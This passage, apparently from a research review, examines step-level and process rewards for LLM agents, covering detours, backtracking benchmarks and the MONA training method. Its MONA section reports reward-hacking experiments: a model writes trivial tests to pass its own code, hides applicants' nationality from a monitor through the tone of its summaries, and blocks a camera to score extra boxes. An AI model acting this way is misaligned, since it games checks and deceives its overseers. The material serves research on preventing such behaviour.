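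### Rewards for information

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, described earlier, penalises uninformative actions. The penalty does not apply to a first search that changes only what the agent knows, but it may apply to other necessary detours. An agent carrying a key back along a familiar corridor may see nothing new until it reaches the door. In the blocks puzzle, where the agent can see everything from the start, lifting B off C reveals nothing new. Both actions are useful because of what they allow the agent to do next. A training system would therefore need to combine the penalty with a reward for such actions, or make the penalty small enough for the reward for final success to outweigh it.

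The effect of DataPRM's half mark for a correctable failure on policy training depends on how the step scores are combined. Suppose one agent solves a task in four sound steps, each worth 1, while another makes an informative mistake, worth 0.5, before taking the same four steps. If the training reward is the sum of the scores, the first agent earns 4 and the second 4.5, which can encourage unnecessary experiments. Using the mean gives them 1 and 0.9, which slightly penalises even necessary experiments.

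### Separating detours from overall success

The training comparisons differ in what they isolate, and none isolates necessary detours.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues, with and without prover advantages | The effect of adding the step reward | Direct solutions and solutions that backtrack |
| Xi and colleagues, AgentPRM and other reward models in training | Only the choice of reward model as a whole | Tasks with and without a fetching detour |
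| Xu and colleagues, with and without repeated credit | Protection against rewarding the same progress twice | Necessary returns and wandering |
| Chen and colleagues, change in progress and current progress | The effect of paying repeatedly for completed work | Tasks with and without a necessary fall in the score |

Researchers could run a more direct test in BabyAI by building pairs of grids that differ only in whether a door is locked, with the key always in the opposite direction from the goal. They could train copies of the same agent with different rewards and record how often each copy fetches the key in each type of grid. Fetching the key only when the door is locked would show that an agent has learned the detour, since an agent that fetches it every time may only have learned to collect keys.

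## Supervision by approval when the overseer cannot see the point of a step

Most researchers who reward individual steps want an agent to succeed more often, but some also want to make it safer. A system trained only on results may reach them by means that nobody would have allowed, because anything that raises the measured result earns reward. If people reward each step according to how sensible it looks to them, training does not reinforce methods they would reject. But they may also see a necessary step back as a mistake, even when the agent does not.

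### The safety case for rewarding steps

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed agents that seek a person's approval for each action, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* names him as the main source of the later idea of process-based supervision. In 2022 the research group Ought argued publicly for supervising reasoning steps instead of results. It said this would help with tasks whose results are not available, such as long-range forecasting, and would eventually prevent catastrophes caused by systems that game the measure of success.

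In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. But when the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained an error 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. The human raters often disagreed, so these reasoning-error rates are rough.

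Their safety argument concerns agents that can influence their own evaluation. An assistant trained on total user satisfaction might earn more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The drawback is that raters must understand the work. An engineer can reward a finished chip design by measuring its power consumption and area, but judging each design decision takes expert knowledge.

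The same study shows how step supervision can penalise detours. Annotators had to mark the first "major mistake" in each solution, and the definition included any step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. A useful experiment that the solver later abandons could fit that definition.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" and reported a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Their step-scoring model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of competition problems, more than a model trained on final answers did. But they used it only to choose among finished solutions, so no model learned to solve problems from the step scores. The labellers also knew the right answers and could follow the mathematics, so the result gives little guidance about steps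 whose purpose people cannot see.

### How MONA changes the training objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the safety argument into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

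MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single judgement:

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer, which may be a person or a model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The optimisation is "myopic" because it ignores later rewards, though the approval takes the action's expected later effects into account.

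Suppose a step earns no immediate reward but lets the agent earn 10 points four steps later. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually credits the step with those 10 points, if the agent finds them. MONA credits it with the overseer's forecast of its value, which might be 7, or 0 if the overseer sees no use for the step.

Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping. Unlike in potential-based shaping, later rewards do not make up for a misleading score at the start of a detour, so the agent's own successes never correct a mistaken approval.

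MONA provably finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy. If the approval instead uses the values of an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better because at every step it picks the action with the highest value under the expert's policy. But those values assume that the expert takes over after each step, so a detour that the expert could not complete earns no credit. Setlur and colleagues' prover has the same limitation.

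### Experiments with exploits that take several steps

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Agents trained with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning received the same step rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also counted later rewards towards earlier steps.

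In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the model had not written.

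The second task was to summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

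The ordinary model scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference to its score.

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 points for each step.

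This exploit resembles a detour because it starts with several moves that lose points and bring no box closer to the hole, but earns more in the end. If the direct route takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 20, the direct route earns 0.94 and the exploit earns 1.80. Agents that optimised over a longer series of steps learned the exploit, but agents trained with MONA did not when the approval came from a perfect forecast of the intended behaviour.

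The researchers also added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox. As the errors grew, the agent that looked only one step ahead failed the task more often. When it could optimise over a few more steps, it performed well again without using the exploit, even with large errors.

MONA's loss of measured reward was harmless in these tasks because the lost reward came from behaviour that the researchers had designed to be undesirable. None of the tasks included an excellent strategy that the overseer couldn't foresee. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of blocking undesirable strategies, but not the loss from blocking excellent ones.

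### A test with learned approval

The perfect forecasts in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced them with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of the exploit, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

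| Training method | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data released with the original study and did not rerun the training. The learned-approval agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. The agent avoided the exploit but usually failed the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit the reward. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour, the exploit or neither.

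### Which detours an overseer can approve

In the earlier login example, an overseer who knows that the site requires a login can approve as soon as the agent leaves the page. The agent can then learn the detour before it has ever posted a comment, which it could not do from an outcome reward alone.

On the eight-step route around a wall, an overseer who doesn't know about the opening and judges by straight-line distance favours the five steps back towards the goal but not the three steps away from it. The agent may occasionally get round the wall by chance and earn the 10 points, but MONA credits them only to the last step, so the first three steps get none of that reward however often this happens.

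| Behaviour | Reward for the final outcome only | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Detour whose purpose the overseer foresees | Can learn it after finding the reward | Can learn it from approval alone |
| Detour whose purpose only the agent could discover | Can learn it after finding the reward | Has no incentive to learn it |
| Exploit whose first steps look pointless | Can learn it after finding the reward | Has no incentive to learn it |
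| Exploit whose first steps look useful | Can learn it after finding the reward | May learn it |

MONA treats the two middle rows alike because the overseer cannot tell them apart. Its main advantage over a monitor is that it works without detecting the exploit, but it cannot make an exception for the useful detour.

An overseer could allow more detours by basing approval more closely on results. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

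| Basis for approval | Detours it can reward | Exploits it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Those the overseer could plan and complete | Few |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Those whose purpose the overseer can see | Those whose first steps look useful |
| Expert forecasters or a prediction market make the prediction | Those the forecasters understand | Those the forecasters foresee but do not report |
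| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Those the overseer manages to complete | Those the overseer completes unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any that work in the simulator | Most that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | Any the agent finds | Any the agent finds |

The last method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers tested a version of the fourth method on the loan task, with a frozen copy of a language model making the decision after each summary. The model being trained soon learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. Labelling steps by sampling completions would allow the same kind of exploit, because those labels also depend on outcomes.

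Designers can also change how many steps ahead the agent optimises. If training counts rewards over the next five steps, the agent can discover a detour that increases its total reward within five steps without the overseer's help, but it can also discover an exploit of that length. In Camera Dropbox, making the camera harder to block lengthened the exploit, so the agent could safely optimise over more steps. Changing the number of steps works well when useful detours are shorter than exploits, but designers usually won't know the length of the shortest exploit.

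Another option is to make each step larger. If the agent proposes logging in, returning and posting as a single step, the overseer sees the retreat together with its purpose. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. But a larger step gives the agent more room to hide an exploit, and MONA does not protect against exploits within a single step.

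### Whether the lost detours are an acceptable price

Farquhar and colleagues think the tradeoff is worthwhile for systems far more capable than people, when nobody can trust the measured outcome. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose exploits they consider limited enough to find and fix.

The case against MONA starts from an example in its own paper. In 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have rejected it, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it. As agents come to know more than their overseers, more of their best actions may look like mistakes to those overseers.

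But more of their exploits may also look like this. In Go, the reward is exactly what the players want, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. In a task with a flawed reward, a baffling move that scores well might be an exploit. Suppose nine in ten strategies that nobody understands each add 5 units of value, and the tenth is an exploit that loses 100. Allowing them all loses 5.5 units per strategy on average. If the exploit loses only 20, allowing them all gains 2.5. The choice depends on how common and how harmful the exploits are, which is hard to measure when nobody can recognise them.

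The loss also depends on how well an overseer can recognise good steps it could not have invented. Farquhar and colleagues argue that evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one, so an agent could still far surpass its overseer. Their tests with random errors in the approval come closest to measuring the loss, and weaker foresight led to more failures. But random errors differ from consistently undervaluing a good strategy, and neither their study nor Heath's tested what happens as an agent comes to know more than its overseer.

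MONA's safety benefit might also be smaller than its drawbacks suggest. It removes a training incentive but does not stop a model from planning ahead. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 warning that a model could learn to optimise for long-term goals within its own reasoning, even if training rewards only single steps.

### Explaining a detour in advance

An agent that knows more than its overseer could share what it knows. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a working module, which would reduce the number of passing tests from 40 to 25. Because the deletion looks destructive without an explanation, the agent might explain that the module stores dates in a format that makes two remaining tests impossible to pass, and point to the relevant lines. The overseer can then check this and approve a detour that it could not have discovered on its own.

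Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations as long as the agent gives them before the overseer decides on approval. They warn that this may make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can earn approval by making a bad action sound good. If an accurate explanation earns approval of 0.6 and an exaggerated one earns 0.8, training reinforces the exaggeration. An outcome reward would at least be lower when the detour failed, but approval under MONA cannot depend on what happens next.

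The overseer can reduce this risk by giving credit only for claims they can check beforehand, such as the date format. This works less well for detours that depend on the agent's experience or a long chain of predictions, which are the detours the overseer most needs explained.

Farquhar and colleagues did not test explained actions, so their experiments do not show how many useful detours explanations would recover. The evidence for the objection is also indirect. Farquhar and colleagues cite sycophancy, in which models trained on human ratings learn to tell users what they want to hear, as a single-step exploit that MONA cannot prevent. In the loan task with the frozen decision-maker, the model also learned to influence a reader through tone while appearing to report facts. But the reader was another language model, and the reward came from the loan decision rather than approval of the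 text, so the result does not show how easily an agent could mislead a careful human overseer.

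## Benchmarks that show whether agents go back

Most agent benchmarks report how many tasks an agent completed, and many also give partial credit for unfinished tasks. Neither score measures whether the agent ever went back, and benchmarks differ greatly in how their partial-credit rules score the same setback.

### Partial credit after a setback

Suppose an agent has four equally weighted subgoals: download sales data, build a table, draw a chart from the table and send a report. It completes the first three, then finds that the reporting system rejects the table's file format. It deletes the table to build a new one, leaves the chart in place, and runs out of steps. It had met three subgoals before the deletion but ends with two.

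Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, give an agent the score of the best state it has reached so far:

rₜ = max f(sᵢ, g), over all steps i up to t

The function f measures how well state sᵢ matches the goal g, for example as the share of subgoals met. The score is a running maximum, so the deletion does not lower it and the run scores 0.75.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, test agents on 175 office tasks in a simulated software company. Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points, and the partial score is

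0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

After the agent submits its work, some programs check the files and websites as the agent left them, and others check the record of what it did. In the example, checks on the final files give 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, while checks on the record give 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026) scores the share of rubric items that pass, but an item fails automatically if its prerequisite fails. If the chart depends on the table, an agent that deletes the table fails both items. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) measures progress at the last turn of a conversation and takes the best of several trials. A second trial can therefore make up for a trial that ends badly, but higher progress earlier in the same trial can't. In the table, both benchmarks are assumed to check the final files.

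| Rule | Agent stops after three subgoals | Agent deletes the table and runs out of steps | Agent rebuilds the table and finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, best state | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, final files | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, record of actions | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| *WebArena-Pro* | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, one trial | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

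An agent loses no points under any of these rules for a detour that it completes. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which follows the checkpoint design of Xu and colleagues, states that a task can succeed even if the agent explored dead ends. On some of its tasks, an agent that produces a correct final file also gets credit for earlier checkpoints whose evidence is missing.

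The rules matter more to a developer who tunes an agent for partial credit. If the agent would finish the rebuilt table with probability p, trying scores 0.25 + 0.75p on average under the *WebArena-Pro* rule, compared with 0.75 for stopping, so trying is better only if p is above two thirds. Under the rule of Xu and colleagues with checks on the final files, the threshold is one sixth, because half of the score depends on finishing. Under the best-state rule, trying is always better.

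But the best-state rule also hides setbacks, because the score can never fall. Ma and colleagues include blocks puzzles and score them by the share of goal relations met. In the puzzle that starts with B on C on A, their published formula gives 0.5 both to an agent that never moves and to one that correctly takes the tower apart but then runs out of time.

Checkpoint totals also don't show whether an agent went back. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Their benchmark gives only half credit for points earned on failed tasks, so the agent must have earned about a quarter of the points on those tasks, on average. These figures don't show whether it never earned the other points or earned them and then lost them. Publishing the unsmoothed score at each step would let readers count how often an agent fell back and later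 passed its previous best.

A low score may also result from flaws in the scoring. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a 2026 adaptation of the benchmark, found some of the original checks reject correct answers over small formatting differences, and others require results the task didn't specify. It reports full success and partial progress separately.

### Models that could retrace their steps

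In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether models go back. Their test, Spatial-Gym, has 500 puzzles in which a model draws a line along the edges of a grid, one step at a time, from a start point to an end point. The line can't cross itself and must satisfy rules such as passing through every dot or separating stones of different colours. A program that takes a shortest route solves only 6.4% of the puzzles, so most need a different line, often a longer one.

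In the basic version, the model can't undo a step, and the attempt fails if the line traps itself. In the other version, the model may retrace its line and continue from any earlier point on it.

| Model | Solved without backtracking | Solved with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.6% | 9.6% |
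| R1 Distill 32B | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Magistral Small 24B | 2.6% | 5.3% |

People solved 98.0%. The models' average barely changed, from 7.9% to 7.7%. If we treat the two versions as independent samples, only GPT-OSS's loss and Magistral's gain are larger than two standard errors, so most of the individual changes could be noise.

The models used backtracking to get out of traps. R1 Distill reached the end point in 88% of puzzles with backtracking, up from 50% without it, and GPT-OSS in 94%, up from 85%. But many of the additional lines broke a rule.

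Kaesberg and colleagues report that about one action in three was a step back. They base this on the total number of steps, which was 1.66 for each step of the finished line. But each undone step adds two steps to the total, one forward and one back, so only half of the extra 0.66 were steps back. That is 0.33 out of 1.66, or about one action in five.

Models finished with shorter lines when they could backtrack. Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that the models used the option to trim their lines rather than to explore other routes. Trimming would move every model's score towards the 6.4% that the shortest-route program achieves, and seven of the eight did move in that direction. On this account, models sometimes undid part of the line that the solution needed because they couldn't tell a necessary detour from a mistake.

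The stronger models seldom stepped back. GPT-OSS took a median of about 1.2 steps for each step of its finished line, compared with 2.2 for Magistral. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that training rewards confident answers and penalises self-correction. They did not test this, and the paper they cite for it introduced PPO, a general training algorithm.

There are simpler explanations. GPT-OSS failed to reach the end point in only 15% of the basic puzzles, compared with half for R1 Distill, so it had fewer traps to back out of. The program also checks the rules only when the line reaches the end point, which ends the attempt. Until then, a model gets no warning that it has broken a rule and has to detect the mistake itself.

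### Agents trained to return to a checkpoint

*Travel Back To Move Forward* trains agents to decide for themselves when to go back. Its method, ReTRAIL, works as follows:

1. The environment saves a checkpoint after each action.
2. When the agent judges that its present attempt is going nowhere, it asks to return to an earlier checkpoint.
3. Before returning, it writes a short note on what the abandoned attempt taught it.
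4. The environment restores the checkpoint. The agent keeps the note and all the work it did before that point.

Training rewards the actions and the notes separately. For actions, it compares each attempt's progress with that of other attempts at the same task, and compares different continuations from the same state. The reward for a note is the progress made after the return minus the progress made on the abandoned branch.

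In Sokoban, progress is the decrease in the true distance to the solution. Suppose a puzzle needs 20 moves and the agent pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. That branch scores 0. If the next branch ends 8 moves from the solution, it scores 12, and the note's reward is 12 before scaling.

As published, this rule can score a recoverable detour lower than an unsolvable position. If the agent ends up 25 moves from the solution, the branch scores −5, while an unsolvable position scores 0.

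The table gives Sokoban success rates for agents that started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. GRPO compares whole runs of the same task, BEACON guides training with milestones, and LaMer trains agents to carry what they learn from one complete attempt to the next.

| Training method | No going back | May choose to go back | Up to three attempts, with recovery after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
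| GRPO | 70.3% | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| BEACON | 77.0% | 76.1% | 84.0% |
| LaMer | 72.1% | 70.5% | 83.3% |
| ReTRAIL | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |

Every agent was limited to 60 model calls, and going back used some of them. Being able to go back slightly hurt the three agents that had not practised it, but it raised ReTRAIL's success rate by 10.9 percentage points, or about 14 of the 128 test puzzles. GiGPO, described earlier, had the highest success rate without going back, at 78.9%, and reached 85.3% with three attempts.

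Most of ReTRAIL's advantage over GiGPO seems to come from its way of exploring. An agent that combined ReTRAIL's exploration with GiGPO's rule for crediting actions reached 90.3% with three attempts. Exploration therefore accounts for about five of the eight extra percentage points, and ReTRAIL's new crediting rule for about three.

The note mattered more in Minesweeper, where the agent must uncover every safe square on a board with hidden mines. ReTRAIL solved 63.5% of boards in one attempt and 95.3% in up to three. When the agent kept the raw record of the abandoned branch instead of a note, it solved only 69.7% in up to three attempts. A failed attempt is very useful in Minesweeper because it reveals the location of a mine on the board the agent returns to. In Sokoban, where the agent sees the whole board from the start, the same change lowered the success rate by only 6.5 points.

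ReTRAIL never directly rewards a good decision to go back. Credit for actions stops when the agent goes back, and later progress counts only towards the note. If the agent can return to either of two checkpoints and only one leads to a solution, both choices get the same action credit. As future work, *Travel Back To Move Forward* proposes crediting the choice of checkpoint based on what happens afterwards.

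The results also depend on being able to undo every action perfectly, which agents that send messages or delete files often can't do. In Sokoban, restoring the checkpoint can reverse even a push that the game's rules make permanent.

### When starting again is better than going back

Going back takes effort that could be used in other ways, so it can help in one task and hurt in another. Kaesberg and colleagues cite *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin et al., 2025), in which backtracking improved language models' performance on Sudoku but worsened it on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

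One likely reason is how soon a mistake becomes visible. In Sudoku, a player can spot an error as soon as a digit repeats in a row, when most of the grid may still be right. In Countdown, a calculation that leads nowhere often looks the same as one that works until the player has used the last number, and by then little of the work may be worth keeping.

Suppose a model can use 1,000 tokens on a puzzle. A direct attempt takes 250 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, while an attempt with backtracking takes all 1,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. Four independent direct attempts would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of producing at least one correct answer. If a program can check the answers, as it can in Countdown, the model does better by starting again than by backtracking. If visible errors raised the success rate with backtracking to 85%, backtracking would be better.

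Agents often can't make this trade, because a fresh attempt means repeating all the earlier work, or because the first attempt has already changed the environment. Choosing to go back gained ReTRAIL an average of 1.3 points across its four benchmarks on tasks with short reference solutions, compared with 7.8 points on tasks with long ones. *Travel Back To Move Forward* cautions that the long tasks may also differ from the short ones in other ways.

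### Did progress rewards cause the failures?

An agent that keeps going when it should turn back may have learned to do so from a progress reward, but other causes would produce the same behaviour. It may not have noticed the dead end, or it may have forgotten where it could return to. The agent that Ma and colleagues tested kept only its recent interactions once the record grew too long, so it could lose track of an earlier choice. An agent may also have no way to undo its last action, or too few steps left to try going back.

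In Sokoban, giving GRPO, BEACON and LaMer agents a perfect undo did not help them when they had to decide when to use it, so the lack of an undo was not their only problem. All three did much better when a program detected failure and sent them back, which fits the idea that they had trouble recognising dead ends. But that setting also gave them extra attempts, which would have helped anyway.

If training on milestones discouraged agents from going back, one might expect BEACON's agent to use the undo worse than GRPO's. In the same results, however, BEACON's agent lost 0.9 points when it could choose to go back, while GRPO's lost 1.4. This is little evidence either way, because the methods differ in more than their rewards and nobody chose these puzzles to test the point.

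A proper test would train copies of one model under different rewards and give them matched tasks, such as the grids with locked and unlocked doors suggested earlier. The relevant result would be a larger drop in score on the locked grids than on the unlocked ones, not just a lower score overall. The figures below are invented.

| Training reward | Door unlocked | Door locked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
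| Outcome only | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Progress reward that discourages the detour | 92% | 40% | 52 points |
| Progress reward that weakens the agent generally | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The agent scores 40% on locked grids with either progress reward, but only the first specifically harms performance on detours, by 32 points more than the outcome reward does. With 500 grids of each type, the standard error on that difference would be about 3.5 points. Variation between training runs would add to this error, so each reward would need several runs.

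The unlocked grids should also take as many steps to solve as the locked ones, perhaps with a longer corridor. Otherwise the locked grids might be harder only because they are longer. The researchers should also retest each copy of the agent after telling it to fetch the key. If it succeeds when told, it has the skill and memory for the detour, so its failure to try unprompted would suggest that its learned preferences are the cause.

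*Travel Back To Move Forward* comes close to this design in one respect, because it trained the same starting model with two rewards for the notes. One was the usual gain over the abandoned branch, and the other was only the progress made after the return. Success on Sokoban in up to three attempts was 93.7% with the first reward and 84.9% with the second. The choice of progress reward can therefore change how well an agent recovers, even with the same model, tasks and undo. But both rewards applied to the agent's notes about its setback, not to the steps of a detour, and the test did not pair tasks that need a detour with tasks that don't.

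Kaesberg and colleagues also trained a small model on their puzzles. The model received a reward of 0.01 for each step that kept its line on a correct route, a penalty of 0.01 for any other step, and a final reward or penalty of 1 based on the outcome. Its success rate rose from 2.6% to 3.6%. Every training run combined the step reward with the outcome reward, and the model could not backtrack, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether the step reward would have discouraged going back.
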